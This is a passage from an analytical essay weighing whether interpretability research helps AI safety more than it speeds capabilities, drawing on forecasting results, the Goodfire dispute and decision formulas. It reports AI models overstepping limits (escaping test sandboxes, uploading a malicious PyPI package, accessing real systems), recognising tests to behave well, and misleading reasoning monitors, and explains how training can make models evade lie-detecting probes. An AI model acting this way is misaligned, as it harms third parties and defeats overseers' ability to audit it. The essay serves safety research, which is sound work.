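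If the company had kept its reviewers, only one failure would have got through. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the example supports them, because the harm comes from a deployment decision, which regulators and courts can influence. The numbers are invented, and for many jobs 20 failures in 1,000 would be acceptable. Still, a cheaper or more dependable model changes which decisions are profitable, so the cost of a finding includes its effect on deployment.

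Whether companies will restrain themselves probably depends on who bears the losses from their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's favourable example is self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and General Motors decided to close Cruise, both after safety failures. Their unfavourable example is social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on algorithms and regulators did little. People can usually tell that a car caused a crash, but they still argue about which harms to blame on a feed. If interpretability made it easier to show that a particular fault in a model had caused a particular loss, more AI products might follow the pattern of self-driving cars. On the tool view, this would be a benefit that no measure of capability would capture.

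*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that companies have already stopped waiting. It notes that the US armed forces use AI widely and that many people let AI answer their messages without reading them. It also argues that the leading developers are in a race, so even those that care deeply about safety have reasons to tolerate errors in order to move faster. The military example doesn't quite answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a big omission. The racing argument is stronger, although it concerns how companies develop models more than how hospitals and banks use them.

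### The forecasting prediction and its record

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction that other people can check. They think there are few important mental tasks at which AI will leave people far behind, as it has in chess, and that in many areas trained people are already close to the limit that chance allows. One of their two examples was forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at it, particularly when those humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. (Their other example was persuading people to act against their own interests.)

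The forecasting platform Metaculus has been comparing AI bots with professional forecasters since 2024. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and those of ten professionals, usually by taking the median, and scores the two teams against each other on the same questions. A score of 0 means that they did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. These are the results, as reported by Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

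| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots caught up very quickly between mid-2025 and spring 2026. In the summer tournament the p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 94% of the time. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. For the spring tournament, which had 99 shared questions, Metaculus put the plausible range for the bots' true score at −4.87 to 2.37 and warned readers not to call the result a tie.

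The bots haven't overtaken the professionals on this measure, so the results don't refute the prediction. But they don't test it very directly, because the spring questions covered business, health, sport and other topics as well as geopolitics. One was about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the shared questions, but when the bots were more accurate, it was often by a larger margin. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

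Bots have done somewhat better in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, where individual people and bots compete on about fifty questions. The best bot came third in the spring Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading the summer Cup on 20 August, with a human in second place and bots in five of the top ten places. Luck strongly affects the rankings with so few questions, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between teams.

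The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports much the same result on a different set of questions from those on Metaculus. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people, disputes this kind of result in *Not So Fast*. It says it hasn't found language models equal to its forecasters in work for clients, though its sample is small, and notes that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. Both points are reasonable, but the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

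*AI is Not Normal Technology* was therefore premature in describing the forecasting prediction as "already being falsified". It cited evidence that language models had passed the typical member of the public and were about a year behind the best human forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people. In the 2026 results, the bots matched trained people or came close.

The writer Scott Alexander, a critic of the essay, treats the prediction with more respect. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), he calls it a great test case and admits he has not found a decisive refutation. Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about other skills if AI reaches the level of the best people and stops there, but they are probably wrong about those skills if it keeps improving. Alexander expects the answer to be clear within two years.

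Narayanan and Kapoor answered Alexander's earlier criticism in their *guide*, before any of the 2026 results. Alexander had argued that there was no evolutionary reason for people to be as good at forecasting as possible. They replied that they had never meant a biological limit. People forecast with polls, data and computers, and can become more accurate as those improve. Their claim was that forecasting, unlike chess, gains little from enormous amounts of calculation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can be nearly as accurate as possible. They added that advances in AI could also improve human forecasting.

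The last part of this reply makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the latest AI, the comparison is between AI and people with AI, and the people can match the AI just by copying its answer. The original wording, "simple automated tools", is more informative and worth holding them to.

It also matters how large a lead would count as meaningful. In a later post, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives 70-30 odds that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters, and tries to work out what that would look like. If a prediction market full of excellent human forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, Alexander roughly estimates that the best possible AI would have given it between 54% and 62%. Alexander would find that exciting, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say they had been right if the figure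 were 54%.

A clear lead for AI would undermine their claim about human limits, but it wouldn't show that AI systems develop goals of their own. A program that only forecasts elections is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, even if it forecasts them better than anyone alive. But it would be harder to supervise, because nobody could tell an insightful forecast from a mistaken one until the votes were counted. Its users would therefore have a much stronger reason to want to know how it reached its answer.

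## The cost if AI systems may become dangerous agents

On the agent view, capabilities spillover does harm mainly by leaving researchers less time to learn how to detect and prevent dangerous goals before AI systems become powerful. Developers can also make an interpretability tool useless for detecting such goals by training models on its output. A project can cause either problem without the other.

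### The race between interpretability and capability

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". He wanted a checkup for AI, like an MRI scan, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Testing a model from outside can't fully replace this, because a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence about whether it is deceptive. Amodei compared relying on them to asking people whether they are terrorists.

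Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years (between about 2030 and 2035). But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, in which case the scan would come three to nine years late. Anthropic set an earlier goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

When a finding speeds up both the scan and powerful AI, the gap between them changes by the difference. If it brings the scan forward by 30 days and powerful AI forward by 10, roughly the lead time from a 5% saving in training computation, the gap shrinks by 20 days. That is a tiny improvement compared with a gap of three years. If the scan were useless until it was finished, hardly any single finding would matter in either direction.

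Amodei thinks even partial progress in interpretability is useful, since every advance lets people diagnose more of a model's problems. On that view, losing a day of research means losing whatever researchers would have learned that day. He mostly proposed ways to gain time. He wanted more interpretability researchers, and export controls on chips to China, which might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. He saw "few meaningful downsides" in these proposals.

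In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares supported the research and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that a field successful enough to make a real difference would "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". He therefore wanted researchers to stop sharing insights openly before the field reached that point, though he thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

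The argument assumes that interpretability helps engineers build better models before it provides protection. On a hypothetical scale of understanding from 0 to 100, engineers might start to get valuable ideas for better models at 40, while auditors could reliably expose a scheming model only at 70. Progress from 40 to 70 would then bring dangerous systems closer without yet providing that protection. If Amodei is right that partial understanding gives partial protection, the same progress would also make models safer.

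Soares offered the order as a guess, but it is plausible. An engineer can use one correct insight without understanding the rest of the network, whereas an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden goal needs a much more complete understanding to know that nothing important is missing.

### Whether safety value and capability value rise together

In the same 2023 debate, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq made the broader claim that understanding networks, aligning them and improving them are "all one tech tree". Bushnaq argued that quantum mechanics, similarly, doesn't divide neatly into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors.

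Bushnaq set a very high standard for useful understanding. Researchers should be able to read off how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, chooses its moves, and then write the same algorithm by hand in the programming language C. They should also be able to hand-code a language model roughly as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, without any training. People who could do that could probably also build something better. Developers found today's architectures largely by guesswork, and Bushnaq saw little sign that these were close to the best possible with existing hardware and data.

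The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The better people understand a network, the better they can align it.
2. The same understanding lets them improve it, more or less in proportion.
3. In 2023, researchers understood very little about how any large network worked.
4. Interpretability had therefore done little for safety or for capabilities, and if the field succeeds it will do a lot for both.

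If this is right, a harmless record so far is only weak evidence that interpretability will stay harmless. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that interpretability will always be harmless and that it will become dangerous once it works well. If it is always harmless, the chance of no serious spillover so far might be 99%. If the danger comes only later, the chance is still perhaps 90%. The clean record should then lower their probability of danger from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48%. (The numbers are invented, but similar ones give a similar result.) The lack of a large, identifiable contribution to any leading model is reassuring about past research, but it provides almost no evidence about whether much better interpretability would be safe.

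The history could also mislead because trial and error gets more expensive as models get bigger. A commenter on Soares's post had doubted that interpretability would help capabilities, because most advances seemed to come from people trying changes and keeping the ones that worked. When each trial costs more, developers have more reason to look for insights elsewhere, though AI systems that run experiments cheaply may since have weakened that reason.

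Bushnaq's standard now looks too demanding for safety work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They could not have written Sonnet 4.5 by hand, but finding one direction in its activations was enough to repair a safety test that had stopped working.

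Capability gains haven't required deep understanding either. Goodfire used a set of probes to reduce Gemma's false claims, and the Qwen team improved a model with gates before it could explain why they worked. So both kinds of value appeared as the tools improved, as one would expect from Bushnaq's second premise, but much earlier and in smaller amounts.

Even if harm grew in strict proportion to benefit, that wouldn't show that the research is harmful. If a finding gains 3 units of safety and loses 1 through faster capabilities, a field with findings ten times as powerful gains 30 and loses 10. The research isn't worth doing if the ratio is poor to begin with, or if capability gains arrive first, as Soares expects. Bushnaq has another reason to expect capability gains first. Making a powerful optimiser pursue a particular target is probably harder than making it powerful, so anyone who solves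 alignment will have worked out most of what goes into strong AI along the way.

### Small fields and chosen targets

A common reply is that the safety field is much smaller, so the same result speeds it up proportionally more. Suppose 500 people work on interpretability for safety and 50,000 on capabilities (these numbers are also invented). A result that saves each field one year of one person's work adds 0.2% to the safety effort and 0.002% to the capabilities effort. If the two fields are in a race, that hundredfold difference would justify accepting a good deal of spillover.

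This works for findings that save labour, such as a set of labelled lies or a faster way to debug a probe, but less well for findings that increase a field's output in proportion to its size. A method that cuts training computation by 5% does so for every developer who adopts it, whether the developer employs fifty people or five thousand. Capabilities teams also have more people to notice a useful idea and more computers to try it on.

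Researchers can also choose problems where safety gains the most. Nanda argued in 2023 that this choice matters more than deciding what to do with a finished result, and that research which would do net harm was probably the wrong project to start. Nanda wanted the field to reward real understanding of models, and would be sad if making them better became the high-status work. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, pointed out that many techniques for making networks easier to interpret also make them worse at their tasks. This limits how much those techniques contribute to capabilities, but also how many developers will want to use them.

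Detecting whether a model knows it is being tested looks like a good research target, because the result matters a great deal to auditors and it is hard to see how it would make training cheaper. Bushnaq doubts that people can usually make such judgements in advance, and thinks they will often learn what an insight was good for only years later. The history of associative recall partly supports this view, since nobody in 2016 could have known that it would become a standard test for substitutes for attention. But a researcher doesn't need to predict every use to see that a better lie detector is safer to pursue than a new theory of why transformers learn efficiently.

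Another commenter on Soares's post would accept a sizeable loss of time in exchange for interpretability tools. Comparing two worlds five years on, the commenter preferred the one where capabilities are six months further ahead but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does. In the other, capabilities are six months behind and nobody has those tools. A typical finding speeds up capabilities by far less than six months, and the preference seems reasonable if the tools can expose a dangerous model. If they can't, the only benefit for the lost six months is better debugging.

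The related hope that capability advances based on interpretability will themselves be easier to understand may hold for a single component, but not for a whole model. H3's designers could explain what its delay and its memory were for, but those explanations would not reveal the strategies that a large language model built from H3 layers would learn.

### How training can spoil a held-out test

A held-out test is a check that developers keep out of training so that they never optimise the model to pass it. Schools keep exam questions secret for the same reason, because if students see them beforehand, a good mark may mean only that they memorised the answers.

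Many people with the agent view want to use interpretability as this kind of test. Training that rewards good behaviour might produce a trustworthy model, or one that conceals its aims and behaves well only when someone is watching. A lie detector that wasn't used in training would give an auditor some independent evidence about which kind of model it was.

Training can stop a lie detector from working. Suppose a model has only two activations, and a probe reads the first. Honest answers give (1, 1) and lies give (4, 1), so the probe scores honest answers 1 and lies 4. The developers then penalise high scores during training. The model can lower its score by lying less, as they want, or by continuing to lie but representing the lie as (1, 4). The probe would then score both lies and honest answers 1, so the developers couldn't tell from the scores that the model was still lying.

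The developers could still recover here if they had fresh examples of lies. They could train a new probe that uses the second activation, which now separates lies from honest answers. But if they penalise the new probe's score as well, and keep replacing the probe, the model might end up representing lies as either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and honest answers as either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The average for each group is (0, 0), so the difference-of-averages method finds no direction. No other weighted sum of the two numbers can separate the groups either. A more complicated probe could still separate them by checking whether the signs match.

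Real models have thousands of activations and many more places to encode a lie. Experiments are needed to find out whether the encoding would shift like this in real models, and how far. Much of the 2026 dispute was about what to do before anyone knows the answer.

### The dispute over Goodfire

The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire announced its intentional design programme along with $150 million in new funding, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire described ordinary training as an "astronomically expensive lottery ticket", because developers find out what a model has learned only afterwards. Goodfire's critics, many of them in the AI safety community, thought finding out afterwards was partly an advantage. When developers train on behaviour and inspect the model's internals later, nothing in the training pushes those internals to look good.

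Some of the critics called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda's reply to them, described the objection more narrowly. The commenter said that Goodfire appeared to be planning to charge leading AI companies for help using model internals in training, when the world needed interpretability as its held-out test for alignment. The commenter could not see how else Goodfire would make enough profit to justify its valuation.

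Nanda doubted that this was the plan. He argued that there were only about five possible customers, that each could rediscover the method for perhaps $25 million or less, and that the hard part would be making it work on a company's private systems. Thomas McGrath of Goodfire told critics that the company should use such techniques in a risky setting like a frontier training run only if someone found a strong solution to the held-out test problem. One critic called this a substantial update and supported research to measure the size of the effect.

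Nanda also disagreed with the critics' premise. All training rewards an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Developers already train on behaviour, which a model can learn to fake, and Nanda saw no fundamental reason to allow that but forbid training on internals. Internals might even be better for some purposes, such as checking whether a model did the right thing for the right reason.

The critics answered that if a model trained on behaviour learns to fake good behaviour, an auditor can still look at its written reasoning, and then at its activations. Once developers have trained on the activations too, there may be nothing left to check. I think this is the stronger argument, but it assumes that interpretability works as a check, and Nanda wasn't convinced. "We don't have lie detectors that I trust," Nanda wrote, adding that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its pre-release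 reports was still experimental and that no decision depended on it.

There is growing evidence that interpretability works for auditing models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. One copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to contain real information about the activations. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed their findings with independent methods. The training changes only the copies, not the model under audit, so it doesn't spoil the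 test.

A tool that detects a model's unspoken awareness of being tested is not yet a lie detector that an auditor could rely on for a release decision. But interpretability is a young field and may be far more useful as a test in two years than it is now, so its being unproven today is a weak reason to conclude that little is at risk.

Critics also worried about the burden of proof. One commenter expected companies to use any technique that seemed to stop reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) unless someone had already shown that it taught models to hide things. The commenter cited written reasoning as a precedent, saying that Anthropic originally trained against it and OpenAI had to write a whole paper to argue that such training leads to concealment. Nanda thought the equivalent research on internals would be easy enough to give to a junior researcher. But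 people would also have to show that the tool had been useful before training broke it, which was easier for written reasoning because anyone can read it.

### Which kinds of training do the most damage

Developers can use a probe in training in several ways, and the danger probably varies a lot between them.

With direct gradients, the training procedure calculates how the probe's score depends on each activation. In the two-number example, lowering the first activation by 1 lowers the score by 1, and changing the second has no effect on the score. Training can therefore target exactly the activations that determine the score, and defeat the probe without changing a word of the answer.

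Training with a reward uses only how well each answer scored, without information about which activations were responsible. It might still teach the model to evade the probe, since it reinforces any internal pattern that happens to come with good scores. Nanda was less concerned about rewards than about direct gradients. One commenter suspected that rewards were the greater concern, because direct gradients would mostly break the one probe in use, while evasion learned from rewards would carry over to other probes. Nanda replied that nobody knew and that he wanted someone to run the experiment.

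Goodfire's method for reducing hallucinations is more cautious than either description suggests, because its probes run on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could still learn to write falsehoods in a style that those probes miss, but a new probe on the trained model might detect them.

Developers also have to choose whether to retrain the probe while they train the model. If they leave it unchanged, or "frozen", and the model learns to get around it, they can probably train another one afterwards. Goodfire found that even its original probes still worked on the trained Gemma. Nanda worried more about replacing the probe every hundred steps or so. Each replacement blocks the model's latest way of evading detection, so training keeps changing the model until it has no representation that an ordinary probe can find. Nanda also expected retraining to make the method more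 effective, which would tempt a developer in a hurry.

A reader objected that this was inconsistent. If the first round of training probably leaves a model that people can still probe, the second should too, so developers who accept the first risk should accept the next. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts far more pressure on the model's readability. That seems right. Even if each round had only a 5% chance of making the model unreadable, the chance over twenty rounds would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the risk stayed the same.

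The risk also depends on what the probe measures. Nanda guessed that training a model to write tidier code, or to suit a user's language and culture, would hardly affect an auditor's ability to detect deception. Training it against reward hacking might, because the model could learn to hide the same internal signs that reveal deception. This is awkward for anyone who mainly fears capabilities spillover, because the uses with the best safety motives may do the most damage to deception detection, while those that most resemble ordinary product development may only leave somewhat less time to prepare for dangerous AI.

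To measure the damage directly, researchers could give a model a known tendency to lie, train one copy against a probe and another without it, and then test both with tools not used in the training. If those tools caught 90 of 100 lies in the ordinary copy and 85 of 100 in the copy trained against the probe, developers could accept the loss. If they caught only 20 in the copy trained against the probe, the technique would have hidden the problem. Nanda raised the possibility that a more complex probe would survive when a simple one breaks, but didn't know whether it would. This experiment could help settle that. It would still leave some doubt about future models, which might hide things in ways that a planted tendency to lie doesn't reproduce.

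### Misbehaviour and less revealing reasoning in 2026

In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in truly real-world conditions. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

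Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September that added a fourth case. In each case, the company had asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account at PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

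Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. By September, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about what the model believed based on what it had written. Its researchers had rerun the model from points in the middle of the incident, with the evidence edited to make the internet look more real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies shown individual pieces of the evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

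The researchers also examined the model's activations. According to Anthropic, these "weakly" suggested that what the model said was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. Most of the case against the model's explanation came from the reruns. Even so, whether a model's statements match its internal state is the kind of question for which people with the agent view want a detector that nobody has trained against.

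The incidents don't show that Claude had goals of its own. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between copies and no attempt to evade oversight. It attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model continue. Someone who sees AI as a tool could call this a bad product failure made worse by a badly configured test. But Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, so they would be a weak basis for ruling out anything worse.

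More reports followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described much milder behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) returned to Mythos 5, which Britain's AI Security Institute had tested with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. The test conditions were unusual, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often this would happen in everyday use.

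Over the same period, written reasoning became a less dependable check. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how networks work. It now gives more weight to research that should help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly.

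A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model writes plenty of it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and the monitors missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's references to a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place. But the filters against hacking that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three original incidents.

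Losing the probes that check a model's activations does more harm when reading the model's reasoning catches less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading the reasoning catches 80 of every 100 harmful actions and that probes catch half of the rest. Ten get through, or 20 if training makes the probes useless. If reading the reasoning catches only 40, then 30 get through with working probes and 60 without them. Losing the probes therefore lets through 10 more harmful actions in the first case and 30 more in the second. This assumes that the two checks fail independently, which they may not. The same arithmetic applies if the PyPI incident is regarded as an ordinary product failure, because investigating such a failure also requires a tool that the model hasn't learned to get around.

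## Weighing a finding when it is unclear which view is right

Researchers who aren't sure whether AI systems will become dangerous agents still have to decide which findings to release. A short formula can show how much that uncertainty matters, but only as an illustration, because nobody knows the numbers that go into it.

### A simple decision rule

Let p be the probability that AI systems become dangerous agents, and L the loss from a catastrophe that such agents might cause. B is the ordinary benefit of releasing a finding, such as more reliable products. If systems do become dangerous agents, release lowers the chance of catastrophe by S, because people get better at detecting bad goals, and raises it by A, because powerful systems arrive sooner. Release is worthwhile when:

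B + p(S − A)L > 0

If S is at least as large as A, people with either view should favour release. If A is larger, they part at:

p = B / ((A − S)L)

Anyone whose p is below this threshold should release the finding, and anyone whose p is above it should hold it back.

If B is 1 and L is 10,000, the catastrophe is as bad as losing the ordinary benefit of 10,000 findings. If release raises the chance of catastrophe by a net 0.1 percentage points, the threshold is 1/(0.001 × 10,000), or 10%. If the net increase is 0.01 percentage points, the threshold is 100%. Suppose one researcher puts p at 2% and another puts it at 50%. With the larger increase, release is worth 0.8 to the first and −4 to the second, so only the first would release the finding. With the smaller increase, release is worth 0.98 and 0.5, so both would release it despite their large disagreement about the danger.

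A finding's lead time gives a rough guess at A. Suppose that losing a year of preparation for dangerous agents adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe (an invented figure). Each lost day then adds about 0.014 points. For a finding with no safety value, the threshold is 73% if the expected lead time is one day and 7% if it is ten days. A 5% saving in training computation could have an expected lead time of one day if there is a one-in-ten chance that developers adopt it, or ten days if they are certain to.

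### What the rule leaves out

The thresholds depend heavily on L, and 10,000 is a low value for it. If the ordinary benefit of a finding is worth a million dollars, an L of 10,000 means a loss of ten billion dollars, which is closer to the damage from a serious hurricane than to human extinction.

| Net rise in the chance of catastrophe | Threshold for p if L is 10,000 | Threshold for p if L is 1,000,000 |
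|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 100% | 1% |
| 0.001 percentage points | None (release at any p) | 10% |

If L is a million and the net increase is 0.01 points, even the researcher who thinks dangerous agents are only 2% likely should hold the finding back. The larger L gets, the less B matters, until the decision depends almost entirely on whether S is larger than A. At that point the two researchers could settle most of their disagreement without agreeing on whether AI is a tool or an agent. But no experiment could detect a difference of 0.01 points, so a researcher can easily get the answer they want by adjusting a number that nobody can check.

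The formula also compares only releasing a finding now with never releasing it. Take p = 10%, L = 10,000 and a net increase of 0.08 points. Releasing now is worth 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. Suppose instead that a year's wait would show whether AI systems were becoming dangerous agents and would halve the ordinary benefit. Waiting, and then releasing only if they weren't, is worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. A year probably wouldn't settle the question, but even partial information has some value because publication can't be undone.

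Another omission is catastrophic misuse, which could happen even if AI systems never have goals of their own. A finding that helps people remove safeguards might have a negative B.

Finally, p is about future systems, and present ones are a poor guide to it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger (evhub) wrote that most current language models seem pretty well aligned, but that future ones remain very worrying. The post includes a graph by Chris Olah that treats the difficulty of AI safety as a range of possibilities. S and A probably vary with that difficulty. If safety is easy, developers will manage with or without the finding. If it is nearly impossible, the finding won't be enough, and losing a few days won't change much either. The finding has most of its effect, good or bad, if the difficulty is somewhere in between.

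### Olah's bet on understanding

Olah's 2019 position, as Hubinger reported it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, implies that S and A rise together. In his view, the acceleration and the field's shift towards understandable systems would both happen only if designing models through understanding worked better than trial and error.

Interpretability would keep one safety benefit, auditing, in either case. Olah considered this its most important use, because a developer who finds that a model has learned the wrong thing can throw it away and train another. His team at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

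Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditing lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 points whatever happens. Suppose also that there is a chance q that understanding beats trial and error, in which case faster capabilities raise the risk by 0.1 points and the shift in the field lowers it by some amount. If that amount is 0.12, the research lowers the risk overall, whatever q is. If it is only 0.06, the expected reduction is 0.01 − 0.04q, which is positive only when q is below 25%, so interpretability would lower the expected risk only if it were unlikely to be of much use to engineers.

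So a lot depends on how much the shift would help. Olah argued that the effect would be large, partly because habits would change. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have seen somebody analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when a bridge hasn't been analysed. Similarly, if partly understanding a model became normal, whatever remained unknown about it would start to look alarming. Olah also tried to change what researchers got credit for. Machine-learning conferences mostly rewarded record benchmark scores, so he founded *Distill*, a journal that published explanations and visualisations of models.

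So far, progress has come mostly from trial and error, as the history of attention suggests. Goodfire's work on Ai2's Olmo models is perhaps the closest to deliberate design. In that work, the same understanding helped both safety and capability, as Olah had hoped, but one project falls far short of changing what the field considers normal.

There is also some evidence that trial and error can make models easier to understand. In 2019 Olah thought that more capable networks tended to have clearer concepts, up to about human level. Nick Cammarata, who worked with him on early circuits research and is now at Goodfire, returned to InceptionV1, the image model they had studied. He reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of them were after architectural improvements, with no change in the model's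 size or training data. Other engineers had devised those improvements to help deep layers learn, rather than to aid interpretability. If this is common, the field could get some of Olah's safety benefit without first adopting deliberate design, which would weaken the link between S and A that his bet relied on.

### Microscope AI

Olah also questioned whether people had to build agents at all. His alternative was "microscope AI", which extracts knowledge from a model instead of letting the model act. It would work roughly like this:

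1. Developers train a model to predict a large body of data.
2. Researchers use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned about the data.
3. People, or some automated process, use that knowledge to decide what to do.

Suppose a model learns to predict kidney failure from blood tests, and researchers discover that it relies on the ratio of two proteins. They could test the ratio in a clinical trial, and doctors could then use it without ever consulting the model about a patient. Google Translate, by contrast, is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because people use the translations it produces. A microscope version would give people access to everything the system had implicitly learned about language.

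Reading a model's internal knowledge directly avoids a problem with ordinary tools, whose users have to trust the output. A deceptive model could recommend a harmful treatment, but it has less opportunity to mislead people who ignore its recommendations and read its internal knowledge instead. They would still need to read it correctly.

Olah generally thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, and mostly bet on the other uses of interpretability. He largely accepted Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools, and a microscope is slower still. In the kidney example, a rival hospital could run the model on its patients while the first hospital was still planning its trial. Extracting the knowledge would also be a huge job. Olah believed researchers could in principle translate a whole network into code people could understand, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel,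 the core of a major operating system.

He saw two ways it might still happen. The machine-learning community might turn away from agents, or the largest coalition of AI developers might have a strong enough lead, and good enough interpretability tools, to use microscopes for a while. Neither describes the industry in 2026, when the leading developers sell agents and are probably only months apart.

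Another difficulty is that Olah expected models beyond human level to develop concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien to people. A microscope would then work worst on the knowledge that people most lacked. Hubinger was more hopeful and thought an overseer with AI assistance might be able to keep up.

The approach is still workable on a smaller scale in science, where a discovery can be worth waiting for. Goodfire wants to extract knowledge from specialised models in much this way. Someone with the tool view can support that as ordinary research, and someone with the agent view may like that nobody has to put the model in charge of anything. But a general-purpose microscope would require a very thorough understanding of networks. If Soares is right, engineers would learn how to build stronger models well before anyone had finished the microscope.

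### The turn to practical work

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from trying to understand whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven colleagues at DeepMind published on 1 December 2025, announced that the team had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering. In the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

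The DeepMind team now starts with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they think someone is testing them. It then picks a task on today's models that gives some evidence of progress, and tries the simplest methods first. The team changed its approach partly because sparse autoencoders had disappointed it. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to make them reproduce a model's activations more accurately. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled learning little from the first half of that year. When the team tried using the autoencoders for particular jobs, they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but did worse than ordinary probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

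The repair of Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits the same pattern. The steering vector that worked came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda called this approach "incredibly stupid methods" and meant it as praise.

Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey describes three areas of work: monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't express in words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and studying the basic science of how models think and generalise. The team made the change mainly because Anthropic had real incidents to investigate, and the investigations often depended on what a model had been "thinking" when it acted.

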